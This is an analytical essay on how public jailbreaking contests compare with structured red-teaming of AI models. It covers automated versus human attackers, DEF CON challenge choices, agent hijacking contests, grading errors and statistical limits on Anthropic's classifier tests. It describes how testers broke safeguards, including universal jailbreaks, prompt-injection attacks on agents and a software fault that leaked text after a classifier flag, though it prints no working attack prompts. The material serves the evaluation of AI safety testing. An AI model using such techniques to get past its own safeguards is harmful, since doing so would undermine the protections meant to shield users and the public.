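Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They held an open contest with more than 500 participants and ran an automated search against some of the same targets, which were AI agents with various added defences. On the 29 scenarios that both methods covered, the participants collectively broke all 29 and the search broke 20 (69%). A fixed set of older attacks, of the kind that developers of such defences often use to test them, broke none.

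A good part of the crowd's lead comes from how the researchers counted successes. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and as many as several hundred people tried each one. If 300 people each had a 2% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The researchers ran the search once per scenario, with up to 800 attempts. If its failures were due only to bad luck, three separate runs would have broken about 97% of the scenarios. Some of the failures probably had other causes, but Nasr and colleagues also expect more runs to help the search a lot.

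Individual people did about as well as the automated search. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75% of them, about two more than the search, and the other two contestants did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues warn that even this comparison isn't quite fair, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The contest also shows that a crowd's average success rate can be a poor measure of a defence. Against one of Google's models, contestants succeeded in 9.3% of attempts without an added defence and 23.8% with one. The defence may have weakened the model, but it's at least as likely that different people took the two challenges, or that contestants had learned from the first before trying the second.

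A larger dataset seems to favour automated attacks over manual ones. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free website with 30 challenges that involve breaking a language model. Only about 5% of users automated any part of their attacks. They solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

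The Crucible study and Nasr and colleagues' study each favoured the method that its organisers' company is known for. All the researchers in the Crucible study work for Dreadnode, the security company that built the site and stands to gain if customers believe in automated attacks. The two people who organised the human side of Nasr and colleagues' study work for HackAPrompt, which runs contests for people. These commercial interests don't make either result wrong, but the Crucible comparison has a bigger problem because users chose for themselves whether to automate.

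People who write attack programs are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones averaged eight. The comparison is harder still because the researchers began by labelling any session with ten or fewer attempts as manual, which put people who gave up quickly into the manual group. Mulla and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction. People have no reason to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute or two, so the automated group faced harder problems on average. On two challenges, about half of those who automated their attacks succeeded and nobody succeeded by hand, though few people tried either challenge by hand.

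The people who automated their attacks on Crucible were members of the public, like everyone else there. Crowds and chosen testers can both use software, so its advantage over manual attacks would favour structured red-teaming over public jailbreaking only if developers had better software or could afford to run it for longer.

### Automated attackers in 2026

Developers can run automated searches for longer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports spending more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used the jailbreaks it found to improve the model's safeguards. It still brought in human experts and outside testers, so it evidently didn't expect software to find everything.

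In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it had automated some of its own work with an attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Help Net Security reported the same year that OpenAI's GPT-Red had outperformed human red-teamers on a prompt injection test.

Other automated attackers have done less well against the strongest models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts that software assembled from known kinds of attack. FAR.AI called a technique universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weakest models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that an attacker with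 its tools could spend $58 to develop a jailbreak that worked on Grok in every field, but would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either of the two strongest models, if this method could find one at all.

A model can pass that test and still give harmful answers. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian research institute AI4I ran automated attacks on two models, including Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 different harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI was looking for techniques that get harmful answers across most of a field, while AI4I counted successes on single requests. Few volunteers would work through 7,826 requests, and a prize for the first universal jailbreak gives them no reason to.

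People may still be better than software at thinking of new strategies. Nasr and colleagues reviewed the attacks their search produced and noticed no strategy that wasn't already in the research literature or on the internet. FAR.AI's software also recombined existing ideas, some of them from public forums. FAR.AI found that, for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as its low-effort attacker. This favors using skilled people, whether they come through an open contest or a contract.

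None of these 2026 results compares an automated attacker with an open crowd on the same system. Software has almost certainly overtaken the crowd in volume and in variations on known attacks. A developer that wants another million attempts of the kind Gray Swan collected in 2025 can now generate them itself. It is harder to say whether software would also have found what the winning pair found in Anthropic's demo, because the best evidence on originality comes from one search method in 2025 and automated attackers have improved since.

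### Is it the openness that helps?

Crowds succeed partly because so many people try, and a developer could get that benefit without opening the test to everyone. It could hire 500 people, give them a month, grade their attempts instantly and pay a prize for success. If they did as well as an open contest, the size of the group and the conditions of the test would explain the result. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty was similar and had 183 participants, but its conditions differed too much from the demo's to isolate the effect of restricting entry.

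An open call can reach people whom the organizers would not have known to invite, such as the Melbourne lawyer who ranked first on Gray Swan's original site. This could matter a great deal because skill and effort are so unevenly spread. On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved a challenge. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, almost 18% of all attempts. If a few exceptional people find most of the difficult flaws, a test's results depend on whether those people take part.

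After that, however, the developer knows who they are and can invite them to the next private test, as Gray Swan does with its best contestants. Openness may therefore be most valuable for recruiting testers, and a developer could get that benefit without letting the public test every safeguard.

Different people may also bring different ideas. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the best all-round contestant left about seven scenarios unbroken, and other people broke all of them. They may have had ideas that the best contestant didn't, or the best contestant may have run out of time or interest and would have broken the rest with another week. The best contestant wasn't given that extra week, so the results don't show whether breaking the remaining scenarios took different ideas or just more effort.

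Time could also explain why Anthropic's two tests had different results. If Anthropic had closed the demo after five days, both tests would have ended without a universal jailbreak. The winners may have needed the extra days to work out how the classifiers behaved. The prizes, which Anthropic announced only on the third day, may also have attracted stronger entrants or persuaded existing ones to keep going.

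To find out whether openness itself helps, a developer would have to recruit one group by open call and choose the other, then give both the same frozen system, questions, grader, rewards and hours. If one group really does find universal jailbreaks twice as fast as the other, the developer would need about 23 finds from the slower group to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. At the demo's rate of one find in 3,700 hours, each group would need about 85,000 hours. At $100 an hour, the chosen testers alone would cost $8.5 million.

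A cheaper version could count how many questions each person gets the model to answer, because those successes are much more common than universal jailbreaks. All 339 people in Anthropic's demo seem to have passed the first level. But the group that did better on single questions might not be more likely to find a universal jailbreak. Only one of the four entrants who passed all eight levels clearly had a single technique that worked throughout.

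## Which harms does each kind of testing leave out?

A contest or bounty gives participants a target, which limits what they can find. The people in Anthropic's demo would not have noticed if Claude gave worse medical advice in Swahili than in English, because all their questions were about chemical weapons.

Coverage therefore depends on what testers try as well as how many attempts they make. Suppose a model fails in one out of ten Swahili conversations. Five Swahili conversations would miss the problem more often than not and fifty would almost certainly reveal it, but a million conversations in English would never reveal it.

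Volunteers who pick their own targets tend to prefer attacks that are fun, score points, use skills they already have and succeed in a way they can recognise.

### What people attacked at DEF CON

The public contest at DEF CON in August 2023 left an unusually detailed record of these choices. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 participants held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days. Each person had 50 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, and chose from 21 challenges without knowing which company's model they were attacking. Participants earned leaderboard points for successes, and the top three each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%, succeeded.

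The split of conversations across challenges was far from even, as this selection shows. An even split would have given each challenge about 830. The last column divides each challenge's total by eight, the number of models.

| What the contestant had to get the model to do | Conversations | Average per model |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | 294 |
| Get some mathematics wrong | 1,668 | 209 |
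| Invent a geographic landmark | 1,069 | 134 |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 97 |
| Invent or misstate a US law | 435 | 54 |
| Do something harmful in another language that it would not do in English | 414 | 52 |
| Treat similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 24 |

A contestant who got the card number knew at once that the attack had worked. But to show inconsistent treatment, a contestant had to ask matching questions about two groups, compare the answers and convince a judge that the difference mattered, which could use up much of a 50-minute turn. The 414 conversations about other languages had to cover every language except English. If contestants had divided them equally among ten languages, each model would have had about five conversations per language.

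The slides don't explain why people chose the challenges they did. The organisers rated the landmark challenge as suitable for beginners and the language challenge for experts, so difficulty may explain the choices as much as taste does. Higher points don't seem to have had much influence. The broadcaster KQED reported that bias against a group earned 50 points, while a false claim about a historical political figure or event earned 20. Yet the challenge on political misinformation drew 741 conversations, almost as many as the one on "less valuable" groups.

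Contestants' attention didn't match the likely harm either. The landmark challenge drew more than twice as many conversations as the legal one, although someone who relies on an invented law could lose a court case and few people will act on a claim about an invented volcano. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that the attempts contestants submitted to the judges succeeded 76% of the time for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false claims about the law.

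### What non-specialists and other speakers noticed

Some participants found problems that a security specialist would probably not have looked for. Carlos Moreno, who helps lead an arts and culture nonprofit in Tulsa, wanted to know what Oklahoma students might learn from a chatbot about their state's history. He told CyberScoop he asked about William H. Murray, a key figure in the state's early years. The model praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist segregation laws.

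It would have been hard to score points for this, because the closest challenge required false information that a judge could check on Wikipedia, and Moreno's main complaint was about an omission. An omission could leave a student just as misinformed as a false statement.

Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose native language is German, asked the models the same questions in English and German. They were more likely to state false information confidently in German. He finished in the top ten, so the least popular challenges weren't necessarily a waste of time. But Haupt studies AI, and a German speaker without his training might not have thought to make the comparison. German also has far more text online than most languages, so his result doesn't show how the models did in languages with less.

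When the organisers analysed the conversations, they also found that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary use, according to a summary of their final report in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). People often tell a chatbot about their preferences and circumstances, and the model may then give them the answer they want to hear, even if it is false. Testing only for jailbreaks would miss this problem because the user isn't trying to get past a safeguard.

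The organisers could see the pattern because they had kept whole conversations, but they had not labelled the answers by company. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, and others products with extra layers of protection. Outsiders could therefore learn how language models failed, but not which companies' safeguards needed work.

### Graders limit coverage too

A test can cover only harms that its graders can judge. In the 2023 contest, one person got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, told CyberScoop that the judges disagreed about whether this counted. Some thought the model had only described the profession's value to society. Chowdhury thought it had ranked people, since chance alone doesn't decide who becomes a doctor.

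DEF CON's 2024 contest paid for evidence that OLMo, an open model, had violated its model card. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the contest as less flashy and more procedural than its predecessor. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports.

On the second day, the organisers began requiring reports in English because the judges struggled to grade samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. This probably made the grading more reliable, but it also excluded much of what speakers of those languages could have contributed.

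The winner of the prize for best single submission described the rule change in an account for CSET. The winner had shown that OLMo gave legal advice and summarised laws that did not exist, and a warning about professional advice was then added to the model's description. The winner first tested whether the model would accept false interpretations of real laws. It did, but checking each answer took close reading. Answers about laws that didn't exist were much easier to check, because any summary had to be wrong.

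The contest revealed a serious flaw without a panel of lawyers, but a non-lawyer could confirm that flaw. A model's mistakes about real laws may well be a greater danger to its users, and the winner concluded that testing legal advice would require such a panel.

### How instructions change the results

Organisers can steer testers towards neglected harms, but their instructions then affect what the test finds. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using software. Some instructions only asked testers to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. They ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not explain what would count as harmful. Two organisers testing the same system for the same harm could therefore give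 their testers very different instructions.

The researchers then had one language model attack itself and four others. It started from five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, AISI and the Korean university KAIST. It rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the general category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest named a particular poison. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts for each version and tried them all on the five models. Of the 22,500 simulated attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged the answers.

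The broadest instructions led to success in 18.3% of attacks, the middle level in 16.1% and the narrowest in 17.3%. These averages conceal different patterns for the three harms:

| Named harm | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Feffer and colleagues think specific instructions help when they focus the attacker's search, and hurt when they direct it at something developers guard heavily. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and about 5% with more specific ones. An attacker with broad instructions can move on to something easier, as contestants did at DEF CON. Broad instructions may therefore produce more successes but fewer attempts at the harm that worries the organiser most.

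Attack success also varied with the length and content of the instructions. Attacks succeeded 18.0% of the time with short instructions, 14.9% with medium-length ones and 19.2% with long ones. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones give it more information, while medium-length ones do neither. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%), but less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%).

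The evidence on these three features is weaker because the researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original sets it came from. The sets with examples may have differed from the others in another way that affected the results, and with only five original sets, even thousands of attacks can't rule that out.

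The attackers were also models, not people. The main patterns held when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker, but a person can get bored, misread the instructions or remember an experience that the organiser never considered. A definition that lowers a model's success rate might help a person recognise a harm they would otherwise overlook. The researchers say simulations can't substitute for studies of human testers.

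A high success rate doesn't show wide coverage, since a thousand successful attacks may all produce the same harm. In the experiment, the choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. A typical change in the named harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If a test finds little psychological harm, part of the reason may be how the organiser asked for it. Readers need to see the instructions, or at least a good description of them, to tell what a clean result covers. Uninvited jailbreakers have no instructions to publish, so it is even harder to tell what they left out.

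### What public events are good for

*Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It finds that such events let the public judge only systems that companies have already built. A participant can report that a chatbot whitewashes Oklahoma's history, but has no say in how the developer trains it. The report argues that the public should help evaluate harms earlier, and that red-teaming should examine the organisations that build models and the conditions in which people use them, as well as the answers to prompts.

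They also value public events as education, because participants learn to use models while keeping the models' failures in mind. This has some value even if the developer learns nothing, but it doesn't necessarily improve coverage. An 11-year-old told CyberScoop he was proud of breaking "like, probably seven" AIs. He may have learned a lot, but the companies probably already knew that their models invented places.

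An auditor interviewed for the Data & Society report said it was hard even to define a harm without knowing how people would use the model. People who know a particular use can help define its harms. The AI Democracy Projects had election officials, journalists and other experts rate five models' answers about elections. In Tulsa, SeedAI, which helped organise the 2023 contest, worked with the local group Black Tech Street on an event that combined red-teaming with real uses of AI in Black residents' lives.

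In both cases, the organisers sought a particular kind of knowledge. This suggests that a developer that recruits well beyond the security profession can get much of the benefit of public experience through structured red-teaming.

### Who is missing from a chosen team?

Developers often don't recruit that widely. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop in 2023 that even a company with a large evaluation team needed outsiders with different backgrounds "to try things from different angles". The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) on a red-teaming challenge in Singapore describes current efforts as "mostly Western-focused". Neither source measures how many harms a narrower team misses, but such a team could plausibly fail to test for an insult that none of its members has heard.

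Opening testing to the public doesn't by itself attract a varied group of testers. Most participants in the 2023 event were already at a hacker conference in Las Vegas. To make the group more varied, SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, who made up about a tenth of the participants.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designed its exercises to cover the missing languages. In its 2024 challenge, people from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The 2026 challenge had more than 80 participants from 14 countries, whom IMDA describes as experts in fields including AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics. It was also multilingual, but it tested AI applications for data leaks rather than stereotypes. A planned exercise can therefore cover many languages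 and cultures, but only for the harm chosen that year. Organisers who recruit members of targeted groups also have to consider that the work may distress those recruits.

### What crowds can't judge or reach

Crowds are weakest at testing for specialist misuse. None of the 21 challenges in 2023 covered biological or chemical weapons, and few contestants could have judged the answers. Laboratory instructions can look convincing to a layperson and still be useless. The automated grader in Anthropic's demo checked only whether answers were detailed enough to count. Checking whether malicious code runs is easier, but judging how much it would help a capable attacker still takes a specialist.

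The public also usually gets a model only after release, with its safeguards on. Chosen testers can find flaws before customers encounter them, and some of the expert teams that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 tested versions without safety guardrails. Testing those versions shows what the model can do, whereas a tester who gets a refusal from a guarded model can't tell whether the safeguards are blocking dangerous knowledge or the model has none. Comparing an unguarded model's answers with those of a jailbroken one also shows how much the jailbreak degrades them, which matters for estimating uplift, or how much the model would help someone cause harm.

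There are exceptions. At least one model at DEF CON in 2023 had few safeguards or none (CyberScoop called it "naked"), and anyone can download an open-weight model and study it in private. But outsiders need an invitation to get this kind of access to the most capable closed models.

Agents that act on a user's behalf have attracted far more public testing than most other subjects. NIST helped analyse a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, including some that wrote code or operated a computer. The participants broke all 13 models at least once. Gray Swan's even larger contest with AISI in 2025 was limited to behaviours that the organisers specified, but a real user's agent may have access to a combination of email, files and accounts that no organiser has thought to simulate. These contests also counted only successful attacks, so they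 would miss an agent that deletes the wrong folder when nobody is attacking it. This many attempts may also be hard to sustain, since Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are able and willing to do this work.

| Harm | Public jailbreaking | Structured red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist misuse, such as biology or cyberattacks | Tests whether people can get past the safeguards, usually on questions the developer supplies; most participants can't judge the answers | Experts can judge the answers and may get unreleased or unguarded versions; subjects outside the plan go untested |
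| Bias and stereotyping | Draws on varied personal experience, but subtle cases get little attention and judges disagree about them | Can recruit affected groups and assign them specific questions; a team with similar backgrounds may miss what those groups would see |
| Everyday failures in many languages | Users may run into them, but contests give them few attempts and may accept only English | Covers the languages and uses for which the organiser recruits, as in Singapore |
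| Agents acting on a user's behalf | Makes a very large number of attacks on scenarios the organiser writes; largely ignores mistakes that happen without an attacker | Can examine unreleased agents and long tasks in depth, but tries fewer combinations unless software does the work |

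## What does it prove when nobody, or somebody, breaks a model?

A test can cover the right harm and still reveal little about the safeguards. If nobody breaks the model, the safeguards may be strong, or the testers may have lacked skill or time. If somebody does, the model has a flaw, but one success doesn't show how long the next person would need to find another. Readers can't conclude more without knowing how much effort went into the test and whether the graders judged the results correctly.

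### The missing denominator

Uninvited jailbreakers rarely post their failures, so nobody can calculate their success rate. A screenshot of a harmful answer doesn't show whether it was one success in ten attempts or in ten million, or how long the person spent on it.

That makes it risky to compare models by how many jailbreaks people post. If one chatbot has ten times as many users as another, it could attract ten times as many posts even if both are equally hard to break. News that somebody broke a model on its release day is hard to interpret for the same reason. If 10,000 people each spend an hour on a new model that day, they have probably put in more time than everyone in Anthropic's two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers combined. A lack of posted jailbreaks is just as hard to interpret, since people may have failed, not tried, or kept a jailbreak to themselves.

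A developer can see every request, so it could in principle count the failed attacks, but it would have to separate attacks from ordinary use. This is hard even inside a bounty. In its invitation-only bounty of 2024, Anthropic counted 183 of 405 participants as active because they had made at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. In later programmes, it counted queries only from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, since others might have been using their access for something else. These rules are sensible, but they could leave out an attacker who is good enough to avoid being blocked.

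Professional testing doesn't guarantee a usable denominator either. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents about advanced models and found only one result that gave exact figures for both the harmful cases and the total. Even exact figures can leave out the rate users would want to know, which is the share of responses that are harmful. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts to Claude 2 had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful.

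### What the recorded hours can show

Anthropic estimated the hours people spent on its two tests, one with invited participants and one open to the public. The simplest way to use those estimates is to assume that each hour has the same small chance, λ, of producing a universal jailbreak. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then e^(−λ*t*). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/*t*, the highest value still reasonably compatible with finding none.

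The invited bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours, so the limit is 3/3,000, or one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Two months of work by 183 people therefore couldn't rule out that somebody would break the system about once in every 1,000 hours of trying. The 3,000 hours is a conservative figure. Anthropic's central estimate, based on usage logs and participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That estimate lowers the limit to about one per 1,600 hours, although Anthropic warns that the reports may have inflated it.

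For the public demo, the best estimate is one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours, because the estimate is based on only one universal jailbreak.

The two results don't conflict. If the bounty's system had been as breakable as the demo's, there would still have been a 44% chance that 3,000 hours of attempts produced no universal jailbreak. The difference could therefore be due to chance, even if the bounty seemed to prove that the classifiers were strong and the demo that they were weak.

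The same formula gives a rough forecast for a released model. Suppose the public spends 10,000 hours attacking it, and finds come at the demo's estimated rate. The chance of at least one universal jailbreak is

1 − e^(−10,000/3,700) ≈ 93%.

This is less precise than it looks, because the demo's interval allows anything from 7% to near certainty. Still, it shows how much testing a developer would need before it could offer much assurance. For the chance of a find in those 10,000 hours to stay below 5%, the true rate would have to be lower than one per 195,000 hours. Establishing that by testing alone, to the same 95% standard, would take about 584,000 hours without a find, which would cost more than $58 million at $100 an hour.

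### Not all hours are equal

These calculations treat an hour of a beginner's time like an hour of an expert's. Suppose that 100 people each spend 30 hours on a system, and that 99 of them have no chance of breaking it. The other is an expert who would need 50 hours on average. There is about a 55% chance that the expert won't break it within 30 hours, so the test will probably end after 3,000 hours without a find. The limit of one find per 1,000 hours is correct for the group's average hour, but far too low for the expert, who needs only 50 hours on average.

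Something like this happened in one of Anthropic's later bounties. Participants made 569,000 queries to a new version of the classifiers, and nobody found a technique that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But Anthropic says in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Without the footnote, it would still have been true that the bounty found no universal jailbreak, but readers could easily have concluded that none could be found.

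Attackers also learn. All four people who finished the demo did so in its last two days, which would have happened less than 1% of the time if each had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days. People may have put in more hours towards the end, and the levels took time to work through, but they also seem to have made more progress per hour later on. If so, the average rate for the whole week understates what the same people could have done in a second week. This matters for a released model because people can keep attacking it after a contest would have ended.

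Kaur objects to counting individual prompts for a related reason. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, not 100. A second independent trial requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first person learned. Counted this way, the invited bounty had at most 183 trials, and the absence of any successes is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% per person. If 10,000 similar people made the same effort, as many as 160 could succeed.

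The choice of system matters too, but small numbers make systems hard to rank. Anthropic compared four versions of its classifiers by counting "high-risk" jailbreaks. A jailbreak was high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in this table use the same assumption as before, but with queries in place of hours.

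| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| Judges answers together with the questions | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 to 32 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates suggest that the last version is the most robust, as Anthropic says, but all four intervals overlap. If the oldest and newest versions had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15% chance of one find or none in the newest. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between programmes, which could have affected the results as much as the classifiers did.

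The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns that, in red-teaming in general, failing to identify a risk doesn't show that the risk is low, and that the results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds they have and which tools the model can use.

### What a success adds

One successful attack is enough to prove that the safeguards can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". A hobbyist's post can provide this proof as well as a contractor's report, as long as somebody can reproduce the result.

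But a successful jailbreak may not help anyone tell a well-protected model from a badly protected one. AISI broke every system it tested over two years, so another break by its experts would be unsurprising, and the time they needed would be more informative. A failure by the same experts would be much stronger evidence that a model is well protected than a failure by people who rarely break anything.

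Kaur puts this into a formula. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test breaks a model with unacceptably weak safeguards, and *q*₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A failure to break the model multiplies the odds that it is unacceptable by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

In one of Kaur's invented examples, *q*₁ is 90% and *q*₀ is 10%, so a clean result divides the odds that the safeguards are unacceptable by nine. Someone who began with a 50% chance would end with 10%. If *q*₀ is 85% instead, the same result lowers the chance only to 40%.

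Hardly anybody knows these numbers for a real test. To estimate *q*₁, an organiser would have to give similar testers a model it knows to be weak and see how often they break it. Kaur says developers often build suitable models for comparison but almost never publish the results. Such a trial would be especially useful for a public contest, whose organiser knows little about the entrants' skill. If the entrants can't break a weak model, their failure to break a new one is little evidence that the new one is robust.

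### Errors in grading

With only one success to count, a single wrong verdict could double the estimated rate or reduce it to zero. In the demo, Claude itself graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards and deciding whether the two shared enough detail.

Anthropic checked the records and found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Most of the people affected ran the grader again. Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It also regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, where a grading mistake could have changed the number of finishers.

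This audit makes it unlikely that refusals by the grader distorted the result much. It doesn't show that the answers were correct, because the grader checked for overlap with another model's answer. If both models made the same mistake, the grader could have counted it as a match.

In the invited bounty, the grading seems to have been easier to beat than the classifiers. Anthropic believes the best reports mostly exploited the scoring. Some answers gained points for being very long, and others responded to questions that testers had reworded until they seemed harmless. Many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested.

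One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after a classifier had flagged an answer. It didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. The bounty's finding of no universal jailbreak therefore applies only to the classifiers, not to the whole system participants were using.

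### Convincing but wrong answers

A model can also comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models misled the user instead of refusing. Five existing grading methods counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful jailbreaks.

The researchers built a stricter grader that splits an answer into steps, checks each one against web sources, and then checks whether their order would work. It still accepted 42% of the misleading answers. Some of those answers may have been right by accident, because the researchers assumed an answer was wrong if the model had chosen to mislead, and didn't check every one.

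Wu and colleagues then ran their grader on answers labelled as successful jailbreaks in four public datasets. It rejected 51% of the sample from one dataset, 35% from another and 22% from a third, but none from the fourth. The samples were small, at 49 to 77 answers each. They describe the rejections as disagreements with the original labels, not proven errors. The grader is a language model with web search, and in a later check it passed some instructions that were too vague to follow.

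A jailbreak can also make a model less capable. When Anthropic tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But developers can't count on this, because AISI's jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

For some purposes, an incorrect answer should still count as a successful jailbreak. If a model gives incorrect instructions for making a biological weapon, the safeguard has failed even though the user has gained nothing. Wu and colleagues accept this and present their method as an addition to refusal tests. Grading only for compliance will exaggerate uplift, while grading only for correctness will miss safeguard failures that happened to be harmless. Organisers should state whether they measured compliance or correctness.

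### Why success rates don't compare

If a crowd and a professional team report different attack success rates, the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model or better attackers, because the rate also depends on how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft describe this problem in a published study, which reported that a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older one 31%. For each request, the researchers had picked the most promising of 392 answers from the new attack, but had taken only one answer from the older attack. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try would work at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

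They also took 160 requests from another study and put each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, without any jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, though with a different grader. Some of the supposedly harmful requests weren't harmful, such as one asking how paid subscriptions work on adult websites.

Grading errors can also make equally unsafe models look different. In an example from the paper, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. But it wrongly flags more harmless answers from the first model and misses more harmful answers from the second, so the measured rates of harmful answers are 60% and 46%.

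Public contests have all of these problems. Gray Swan's 2025 contest had a success rate of 3.4% per attempt and 12.7% per session. Comparing either rate with a hired team's would make sense only if both groups had the same requests, the same number of tries and graders who made similar mistakes.

### Does a partial jailbreak count?

Anthropic's definition of success may have been the most consequential choice in its tests. On the day the demo opened, the software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He thought a technique that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps" in the protection.

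Anthropic chose the goal because it was worried about attackers without scientific training who want to make a weapon and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. It therefore thinks a jailbreak gives substantial uplift only if it works reliably, on the vast majority of questions, and produces detailed answers. If a process had ten steps and the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6%. Anthropic used a similar calculation, with the same 60%, to argue that the classifiers could greatly reduce uplift, but warned that it was only illustrative. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an attacker who fails at one can try another technique or look the answer up.

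Anthropic paid $95,000 in the invited bounty, nearly all of it for jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions, and its paper reports how many each participant answered. Nine reports got at least half the expected detail on seven or more of the ten questions. By a standard close to the one Anthropic later used for "high-risk" jailbreaks, the bounty could have had nine serious jailbreaks instead of none, though the grading may have inflated some of those scores.

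The demo's result also depends on how "universal" is defined. If Anthropic had counted the borderline case as universal, the estimated rate would have been one per 1,850 hours. If it had counted all four people who passed every level, the rate would have been one per 925 hours.

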